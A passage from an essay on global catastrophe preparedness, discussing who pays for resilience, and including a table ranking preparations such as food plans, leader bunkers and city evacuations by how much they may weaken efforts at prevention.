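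The link between paying and benefiting also makes protection less equal. A rich family can buy a bunker and a rich country can store grain, while people who live from one harvest to the next can do neither. *Natural Disasters Are Less Natural Than You Think* (Cox and Cox, 2016), an extract from Stan Cox and Paul Cox's book *How the World Breaks*, disputes the idea that disasters are purely natural and that nobody is responsible for them. According to a summary by MAHB, a Stanford group concerned with threats to civilisation, the Coxes object that resilience policy calls for threatened communities to adapt but ignores the people who created the danger. For example, a village that did little to warm the climate may have to pay for its own sea wall.

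Part of this criticism does not apply to universal programmes. Switzerland has roughly one shelter place for every resident, so survival there does not depend on owning a private bunker. A public grain reserve can feed people who could not have stored food themselves. But the funding can still be unfair. Finland funds its reserves through a levy on energy, which usually takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. National programmes also leave out people abroad, who may suffer most from a war or from emissions they did not cause.

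In *Resilience and Responsibilities*, Doorn and Copeland examine who should be responsible for resilience to climate change. One possible rule is that those who create a risk pay to protect the people exposed to it. This would be fairer and would also reduce moral hazard, because a country would have a reason to stop increasing the danger if it had to pay for the extra protection. The rule would be hard to enforce against a nuclear power.

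### Which preparations carry the most hazard

No study has ranked preparations for global catastrophe by how much they weaken prevention. But the civil defence dispute and the evidence on floods and climate policy suggest that preparations weaken it most when they protect the people who take the risk, favour one side, or give someone an excuse to continue a profitable activity.

| Preparation | Likely hazard | Main reason |
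|---|---|---|
| Food plans open to all countries | Low | They leave a warring state's own cities exposed and threaten no rival |
| Advice to shelter indoors from fallout | Low | It saves some lives but gives nobody confidence of winning a war |
| Plans to close borders in a pandemic | Moderate | A country that fears isolation may delay reporting an outbreak |
| Reflecting sunlight | Moderate to high | It gives fossil fuel interests an argument for delay |
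| Bunkers for leaders, or shelters on only one side | High | They protect the people who decide, or weaken a rival's deterrent |
| Evacuating cities during a nuclear crisis | Very high | A rival may mistake it for preparation for an attack |

Food plans carry some risk, because the prospect of famine at home gives leaders one more reason to avoid a nuclear war, and a food plan would weaken that reason. But the plan would have to make war much more likely to do net harm. In the most severe war that Xia and colleagues simulated, 360 million people died directly and 5.3 billion were left without food. If all 5.3 billion would otherwise starve, a plan that fed half of them would cut the total death toll by about 47%. War would have to become about 88% more likely to cancel that benefit.

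If the aim is to save lives rather than the species, a refuge for a few hundred people would do more harm than good if it made catastrophe even very slightly more likely, because it would barely reduce the death toll. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping political and military leaders out of refuges and by making clear how few people the refuges would save.
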